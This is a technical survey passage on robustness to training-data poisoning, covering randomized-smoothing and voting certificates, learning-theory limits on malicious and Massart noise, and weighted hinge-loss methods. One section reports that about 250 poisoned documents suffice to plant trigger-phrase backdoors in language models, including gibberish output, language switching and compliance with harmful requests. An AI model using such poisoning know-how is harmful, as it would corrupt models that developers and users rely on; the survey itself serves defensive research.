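*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) obtains certificates against label flips by adding random noise to the training labels. Conceptually, the method flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier, and records its prediction for one test example. It repeats this many times and returns the most common prediction.

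If an attacker has already flipped a few labels, the random flips partly hide the difference. The distribution of noisy training sets changes only slightly, so a prediction that wins by a large majority must still win. With two classes, if the winner gets a share p of the votes, the prediction is safe against r flipped labels as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q))].

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, the right-hand side is 3.23/0.162 = 19.9, so no 19 flips can change the prediction. With q = 0.2 and the same majority, the guarantee covers only one flip. More noise hides the attacker's flips better but makes a 99% majority harder to achieve.

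Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear least-squares classifier, for which they can calculate a lower limit on p directly, without training thousands of classifiers, so the certificate holds with certainty. On Dogfish, 81.3% of test images were both correctly classified and certified against an adversary who could have reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. On the digits 1 and 7, the defence reduced clean accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5%.

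Voting gives larger certificates than smoothing on harder tasks, such as classifying all ten digits. Levine and Feizi report that the smoothed classifier was less than 60% accurate on clean data for this task and could not protect half the test images against 200 flips. Their label-only voting method was 93.9% accurate and protected half the images against 645 flips.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

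Large language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker needs no special access to poison them. Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents are enough to teach a language model a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and the rest had half or twice that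 amount.

The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

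These results seem to conflict with those for SVMs because the attacks differ. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert increased the training set from 100 to 300 examples, they had to flip roughly three times as many labels to ruin a linear SVM, so the share of flipped labels barely changed. Their flips had to overcome the clean examples, whereas clean text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to counteract the backdoor.

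A small SVM with C = 0.1 shows the same effect. A second feature is 1 when a trigger is present and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 for all the earlier clean examples at 1 and −1. The attacker adds 11 examples at (1, 1) with negative labels. Each lowers the second weight by 0.1, and no clean example raises it. The weights become (1, −1.1), so a positive example with the trigger scores −0.1 and is misclassified. All the clean examples, which lack the trigger, are still classified correctly. Eleven poisoned examples have this effect with either 200 or 200,000 clean examples.

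This depends on keeping C fixed. If the defender instead fixes the weight on the average loss, C shrinks as the training set grows, and the attacker again needs to poison a constant share of the data. The SVM is only an analogy for a language model, and Souly and colleagues' largest model was much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their results do not show that 250 documents would be enough to poison those.

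A guarantee stated as a fraction can therefore mislead in two ways. First, a small fraction can still be a lot of data. A limit of 0.1% on 260 billion tokens allows the attacker about 600 times as many documents as this backdoor needed. Second, a guarantee about clean error can hold even when the backdoor works, because inputs with the trigger have almost no probability under the nominal distribution.

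Partition-and-vote certificates avoid both problems because they are stated as a number of examples and apply to individual inputs, including those with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that they cover inputs with a trigger only if the trigger does not already fool classifiers trained on clean data.

This defence would require a lot of data and computation for language models. Guaranteeing safety against 250 poisoned documents requires splitting the training data into at least 501 parts, and 501 is enough only if all the models would agree when trained on clean data. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves 519 million each, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 26 million parameters instead of 13 billion. The number of parts depends on the number of poisoned documents, not the size of the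 training set, so with a hundred times as much text, each model could have 2.6 billion parameters. Every prediction would still require running all 501 models.

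## How much corruption an efficient algorithm can tolerate

Learning theorists study the highest corruption rate η at which an algorithm can still reach a target clean error ε, whatever the corrupted examples look like. This measures the robustness of the whole classifier, whereas partition-and-vote certificates limit what a few hundred poisoned examples can do to a single prediction. No algorithm can tolerate more than a certain corruption rate, even with unlimited time and data. Efficient algorithms, whose running time is polynomial in the number of features and 1/ε, usually tolerate much less unless the clean data have helpful structure, such as a margin.

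### A limit for every algorithm

Two points and two candidate rules are enough to prove the limit Kearns and Li found for malicious noise. Suppose the nominal distribution produces the point (0.71, 0.71) with probability 1 − ε and the rare point (0.71, −0.71) with probability ε. Rule A labels a point by the sign of its first feature, so both points are positive. Rule B uses the sign of the second feature, so the rare point is negative. The learner must work out which rule is correct.

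A clean copy of the rare point, with its correct label, turns up with probability (1 − η)ε. The adversary spends every corrupted example on the rare point with the wrong label, which turns up with probability η. The two labels are equally common when η = (1 − η)ε, or

η = ε/(1 + ε).

The label on the rare point is then a fair coin flip whichever rule is correct, so the training data have exactly the same distribution in both cases. More data would not help. A classifier that commits to one label for the rare point has a clean error of ε under one of the two rules. Solving for ε gives the error that a given corruption rate can force:

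η/(1 − η),

which is about 11% at η = 10% and 25% at η = 20%.

A wide margin does not remove this floor. Both points have length 1 and lie 0.71 from the boundary of either rule, which is a very wide margin.

Randomising helps, because a classifier that predicts the rare point's label at random has a clean error of ε/2 under both rules. Blanc proved that η/(2(1 − η)), or 5.6% at η = 10%, is the best error guarantee that randomised classifiers can give in general. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 1999 that no lower error was possible, but they could reach this error only with more examples than there are possible inputs. Blanc's algorithm needs far fewer examples, but it relies on a usually slow subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest training errors. Randomising also cuts the optimal error from 2η to 1.5η under nasty noise, and from 2η to η when the adversary can change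 only labels.

The 11% floor also depends on a single point appearing often. If every point is rare, a learner can replace the random predictions with fixed ones and make almost no additional errors, so the lower figure applies to ordinary classifiers too.

### Fast algorithms without a margin

Kearns and Li had a slow algorithm that nearly matched their limit. They also found a general way to make a fast learner tolerate some malicious noise. As *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) summarises it, the method runs the learner many times on different samples, then uses fresh examples to choose among the resulting classifiers. If the learner needs 100 examples and η is 3%, about one run in 21 has an entirely clean sample (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%). If it needs 1,000, fewer than one run in ten trillion does. A linear classifier with d features needs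 on the order of d/ε examples, so this approach tolerates a corruption rate of only about ε/d.

Much better guarantees probably require assumptions about the data. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (Talwar, 2020) cites proofs that, in the worst case, it is computationally hard to find a linear classifier whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, even when only the labels are wrong.

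One option is to assume a well-behaved feature distribution. Many results cover log-concave distributions, such as the Gaussian, which have a single peak and tails that fall at least exponentially. For these, Awasthi, Balcan and Long found a fast algorithm that needs no margin and tolerates malicious noise of order ε, which matches Kearns and Li's limit up to a constant factor.

### What a margin buys

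The other option is to assume a margin. Each round of boosting gives more weight to the examples that the current classifier gets wrong, so AdaBoost can put nearly all the weight on a few bad examples. Servedio's smooth boosting (2003) prevents this by capping each of the n weights at about 1/(εn), much as CVaR does.

The cap leads directly to a tolerated corruption rate. A share η of bad examples can hold at most η/ε of the total weight. Suppose no feature vector is longer than 1 and the correct unit weight vector w* has margin γ on the clean examples. Each clean example then contributes at least γ to the weighted average of y·(w*·x), and a bad one contributes at worst −1, so the average is at least

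γ(1 − η/ε) − η/ε.

As long as this is positive, the weighted data still yield a useful rule for boosting to add. It is positive when η is below εγ/(1 + γ), which is 0.09% for a margin of 0.1 and a target error of 1%. Servedio's guarantee is of this order, εγ. Because it doesn't depend on the number of features, it is a large improvement over ε/d when there are thousands of them.

In 2011, Long and Servedio raised the tolerance by a factor of order √log(1/γ). Ignoring constants, this factor is 1.5 at a margin of 0.1 and 2.6 at 0.001. They also proved that algorithms that minimise a convex loss cannot tolerate more than order εγ.

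A small example with two features shows why convex losses get stuck there. Of the training examples, 5% are positive and lie at (0.1, 0), a share η are negative and lie at (1, 0), and the rest are positive and lie at (0, 1). Only the negative examples are bad. The weight vector (1, 0.1) classifies all the clean examples correctly with a margin of just under 0.1. Start with a first weight of zero and raise it slightly. For a loss ℓ of y·f(x), the average loss changes at the rate

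ℓ′(0) · (0.05 × 0.1 − η).

The slope ℓ′(0) is negative, so if η exceeds 0.5%, raising the first weight from zero increases the loss. Because the loss is convex, its minimiser has a negative first weight, which misclassifies the 5% at (0.1, 0). The shape of the loss does not matter, because the examples on the first axis all score zero when the first weight is zero. The usual penalty on ‖w‖² does not change the result either.

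### When the plain hinge loss is enough

The 5% in that example are vulnerable because they are isolated, meaning that no other clean examples pull the first weight in the right direction. Talwar found that the ordinary hinge loss can withstand far more corruption when the clean data contain no such isolated groups.

For a given direction of w, Talwar defines a clean example's pancake as all the examples whose signed distance from the boundary, y·(w·x)/‖w‖, is within τ of that example's. The pancake is ρ-dense if it contains at least a share ρ of the clean examples. The dense-pancake condition requires that, for every direction, all but a small share β of clean examples have a ρ-dense pancake.

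Talwar minimises the hinge loss with ‖w‖ limited to 1/γ, and sets τ to at most γ/2. Suppose the trained classifier misclassifies a clean example that has a dense pancake. The proof rules this out by comparing pulls:

1. Every example in the pancake has y·f(x) of at most ½, where the hinge loss still slopes, so it pulls with full force.
2. Each clean example in the pancake pulls by at least γ in the direction of w*. Together they pull by at least (1 − η)ργn, and no other clean example pulls the opposite way.
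3. All the pulls balance at the minimum, so the bad examples must supply an opposing pull at least as strong.

If the bad examples cannot pull that hard, the classifier cannot have made the mistake. When w is at its length limit, a similar argument works with γ reduced by at most 13%.

The tolerance therefore depends on the summed pull of the bad examples, which is the greatest length that the sum of the vectors yx can have over any subset of them. Under malicious noise, the adversary can place all the bad examples at the same point, so ηn examples of length 1 have a summed pull of ηn. The clean examples outweigh this pull only if η is below about ργ, so the hinge loss tolerates malicious noise of order γ.

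An adversary who can change only labels cannot change the feature vectors. In many dimensions, these vectors point in very different directions and largely cancel. With d features, m flipped examples have a combined pull of roughly m/√d once m is well above d, apart from a logarithmic factor because the adversary chooses which labels to flip. With 100 features and 10,000 flipped examples, the pull is about 1,000, compared with 10,000 if the vectors all pointed the same way. If the margin is a large enough multiple of 1/√d, the clean examples can outweigh a constant fraction of flipped labels, however many features there are.

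Talwar proved that data made up of a few log-concave clusters satisfy the condition if the margin is at least of order log(1/β)/√d. The clean error is then at most β, which can be far smaller than η. This is consistent with Kearns and Li's limit, because the pancake around their rare point contains only a fraction ε of the clean data, too little to outweigh the adversary's examples.

### Reconciling this with the failures of convex losses

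Talwar's condition also fits the earlier examples in which the hinge loss fails. In the two-feature example, the pancake around the 5% contains nothing else, so ρ is about 0.05. The condition then holds only when η is below about 0.5%, which is where the classifier starts to fail.

Long and Servedio's four-example dataset gives a similar result for random flips. Half of the clean data lie at the penalisers' location, so with γ = 0.1 their pull is (1 − η) × 0.5 × 0.1 per training example. The pulls of the flipped labels sum to 0.33η. Talwar's argument therefore guarantees that the classifier gets the penalisers right at flip rates below 13%. In the direct calculation, the classifier fails above about 16%.

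The theorem does not cover the Massart counterexample by Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues. The counterexample's features are spread evenly over a disc, so there is no margin, and vectors in two dimensions do not cancel much.

Ben-David and colleagues bounded the error using the average loss, which a few bad examples can dominate. Talwar's proof uses only the balance of pulls, so it works even when the loss remains large on many examples. The theorem requires at least as many training examples as features, up to a constant factor, so it does not cover SVMs with a general kernel.

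### Weighting examples before the fit

Aligned outliers are what limits the hinge loss to order γ under malicious noise. Such outliers increase the variance of the data in one direction, and Shen uses this to reduce their weight:

1. Discard examples with unusually long feature vectors.
2. Find weights q₁, …, qₙ between 0 and 1 that add up to at least (1 − ξ)n, where ξ is an upper limit on the corrupted share. In every direction u of length 1, the weights must satisfy (1/n) · Σᵢ qᵢ(u·xᵢ)² ≤ σ².
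3. Minimise the hinge loss with these weights, keeping ‖w‖ at most 1/γ.

The constraints in step 2 are linear in the weights, so finding them is a linear program. The cap σ² comes from the assumptions about the clean data. Suitable weights exist because giving every clean example a weight of 1 and every bad one a weight of 0 meets the constraints. The program does not know which examples are bad and may return different weights, but any solution limits the summed pull of the bad examples to

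σ · √ξ · n.

For example, suppose σ is 0.01 and 10% of the examples are bad. Without weights, bad examples of length 1 could have a summed pull of 0.1n. The cap reduces this to at most 0.0032n, which the adversary can reach by placing all the bad examples at a distance of 0.032, where they meet the cap while keeping full weight.

Shen assumes log-concave clusters with a standard deviation of at most 1/√d in every direction, where d is the number of features. The cluster centres are close to the boundary relative to the margin, which is of order log(1/ε)/√d. The pull of the clean examples and the limit on the bad ones then both scale with 1/√d, so how they compare no longer depends on d. The algorithm tolerates a constant rate of malicious noise that does not shrink with ε or γ, which no earlier efficient algorithm had achieved.

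| Method | Assumptions on clean data | Malicious noise tolerated (order) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of a fast learner | None | ε/d |
| Smooth boosting | Margin | εγ |
| Long and Servedio (2011) | Margin | εγ√log(1/γ) |
| Awasthi, Balcan and Long | Log-concave | ε |
| Hinge loss (Talwar) | Margin and log-concave clusters | γ |
| Weighted hinge loss (Shen) | Margin and log-concave clusters | Constant |

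### How large is the constant?

The constant in Shen's theorem is 2⁻³², or about 2.3 in ten billion. At that rate, a training set of ten million examples would almost certainly contain no corrupted examples.

Older guarantees allow much more corruption at ordinary settings. With a margin γ of 0.1 and a target error ε of 1%, Ben-David and colleagues' bound for the plain hinge loss allows about 0.09% of the examples to be corrupted, almost four million times Shen's rate. At this margin, Shen's constant rate exceeds εγ only when the target error is below roughly two in a billion.

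The margin requirement is also severe. It is

γ ≥ 16 · log(2/ε)/√d.

For a margin of 0.1 and an error of 1%, this means roughly 720,000 features. Equivalently, the margin must be at least 85 times the largest standard deviation the theorem allows within a cluster. The theorem also requires about 3 × 10¹⁶ training examples to limit the algorithm's failure rate to 5%.

This figure is pessimistic largely because of the proof. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, and the theorem allows for as many as 64 clusters. With two clusters and the same 1% error, the proof's main condition raises the tolerated rate to about 7 in a million, which is still more than a hundred times lower than the hinge-loss guarantee. The theorem matters because it shows that the tolerated rate need not fall with the target error, but it is a poor guide to how the algorithm would perform on a real dataset.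 Shen notes that this approach cannot bring the rate close to one half.

### Barriers for the weighting method

Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, traces the method's weaknesses to its reliance on variance. (A halfspace is the region on one side of a linear classifier's boundary.) Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction and an adversary controls 0.01% of the examples. If the adversary places them at a distance of 100, they add

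0.0001 × 100² = 1

to the average squared distance. This only doubles it, and a cap with that much slack lets them through at full weight. The average fourth power would expose them, because they add 0.0001 × 100⁴ = 10,000 to a quantity that is 3 for clean Gaussian data.

Li turned this into a barrier by adding small clean clusters at the same distance, with twice as many clean examples there as bad ones. A method that chooses weights without information about which examples are bad cannot distinguish the bad examples from these clean ones, and on average it leaves the bad examples with a summed pull of order √η per training example. Replacing squares with fourth powers reduces this to order η^(3/4), and using the power 2t reduces it to η^(1 − 1/(2t)). At η = 0.01%, the pull is 0.01 for squares and 0.001 for fourth powers, ignoring constants.

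Higher powers raise the tolerated corruption rate, but the running time grows as n to an exponent proportional to t. The tolerated rate never exceeds a quarter of the pancake density ρ, so it does not approach one half.

A second barrier concerns the required margin. It contains a factor of log(1/ε), so a user who wants a smaller error needs better-separated data. Shen suspected that this factor was unnecessary, but Li proved that methods of this kind cannot simply drop it. They either must use powers of order log(1/ε), which makes them slow, or need a margin of at least order √log(1/ε)/√d.

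Both barriers apply only to methods that choose the weights once, using a fixed set of averages. Algorithms that repeatedly refit and narrow the data to examples near the boundary might avoid them, but Li leaves this question open.

Li also proved that, whatever the algorithm, the adversary can force an average clean error of η/(2(1 − η)), the same value as Blanc's optimum, even with a margin and log-concave clusters. The adversary does this by hiding the disagreement between two rules in one small cluster, which requires at least (1 − η)/η clusters of equal size, or nine at η = 10%. The limit does not apply to Talwar's and Shen's guarantees because they require every cluster to be large compared with the corruption.

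### When every feature is +1 or −1

Log-concave distributions are continuous, but many real features are yes-or-no answers. Algorithms for continuous data often assume that few examples lie very close to any given hyperplane. That assumption fails when each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, because half of all examples satisfy x₁ = x₂ and so lie exactly on one hyperplane. Margins can also be tiny. A majority vote among 101 such features has a margin of 1/101 when every example is scaled to length 1.

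In November 2025, Chandrasekaran and colleagues presented the first fully polynomial-time algorithm for this setting. It tolerates nasty noise and assumes no margin. The fastest earlier algorithm with a comparable error guarantee took time exponential in a power of 1/ε, even when only the labels were corrupted.

Their algorithm first identifies the few features with the most influence. If these nearly determine the label, a linear program finds their weights. Otherwise, many other features each matter a little, and their combined effect behaves like Gaussian noise, so the algorithm can estimate the large weights. It then fits the small weights by minimising a convex loss.

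The error guarantee is of order η^(1/25) + ε. Ignoring constants, η^(1/25) is 91% at η = 10% and falls below 50% only when η is below about 3 in 100 million. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say the exponent could possibly be improved. The result shows that a fast algorithm exists but does not yet guarantee useful accuracy at realistic corruption rates.

### Massart noise with a margin

Massart noise gives the adversary much less freedom than nasty noise does, but efficient algorithms with any useful guarantee are recent. Awasthi and colleagues found the first in 2015, for features spread uniformly over a ball. Their algorithm repeatedly minimises the hinge loss within a narrowing band around the current boundary, so flipped labels far away cannot distort the fit. It gets arbitrarily close to the best classifier, but the proof covers flip probabilities only up to about 2 in a million. In 2019,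 Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found an efficient algorithm for any feature distribution and any η below one half.

Results for arbitrary distributions measure error against the noisy labels. The lowest possible error is the average flip probability, but efficient algorithms guarantee only an error of at most η + ε, where η is the highest flip probability. If labels flip with probability 30% in a few places and 5% on average, the best classifier disagrees with 5% of the noisy labels, while the guarantee allows 30%. The error on the true labels could then be as high as 35%. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) cites strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general. When every label flips with the same probability, the average equals the maximum, so the guarantee is within ε of the lowest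 possible error.

There is also a gap in the amount of data. The table ignores constants and logarithms:

| | Examples needed | With γ = 0.1 and ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing time | 1/(γ²ε) | 10,000 |
| Lower limit for common types of fast algorithm | 1/(γε²) + 1/(γ²ε) | 110,000 |
| Diakonikolas and Zarifis | 1/(γ²ε²) | 1 million |
| Best earlier linear classifier from a fast algorithm | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10 billion |

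Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, independently reached the same order of 1/(γ²ε²), which matches the best fast algorithms for uniform flips. Their method, the Perspectron, looks at one example at a time. It moves w in the direction yx by an amount proportional to

2η/(|w·x| + γ) if w agrees with the label, and 2(1 − η)/(|w·x| + γ) if it does not.

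With η = 0.1, the numerators are 0.2 and 1.8. At a correctly classified point whose label flips 10% of the time, the moves cancel on average, since 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8. If the label flips less often, the average move is in the right direction. At a misclassified point, it is also in the right direction and much larger. The ordinary hinge loss goes wrong under Massart noise because distant examples have too much influence, and dividing by |w·x| + γ reduces that influence.

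These limits apply when the features can have any distribution. On well-spread data, Talwar's theorem guarantees a very small clean error for the plain hinge loss if η is below a certain constant. The theorem applies here because Massart noise is a special case of adversarial label noise.

Data requirements can also depend on where the wrong labels fall. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan, 2026) studies Gaussian features without a margin, where the rare class makes up about a fraction ε of the examples. If every label is equally likely to be flipped, about d/ε examples contain enough information, where d is the number of features, but the best efficient algorithm needs about d/ε². With 100 features and ε = 1%, that is 10,000 examples compared with a million.

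Uniform flips swamp the rare class. If 1% of examples are truly negative and 10% of all labels flip, about 92% of the examples labelled negative are really positive, and most of those lie far from the boundary. If annotators instead make mistakes mainly on borderline cases, the mislabelled positives lie near the boundary and still indicate its direction. Averaging the examples with the rarer label then finds that direction from about d/ε examples. Mazumdar and colleagues use this as a first stage, then refine the boundary with uniformly flipped labels. When there are many features, the second stage also needs only about d/ε examples.
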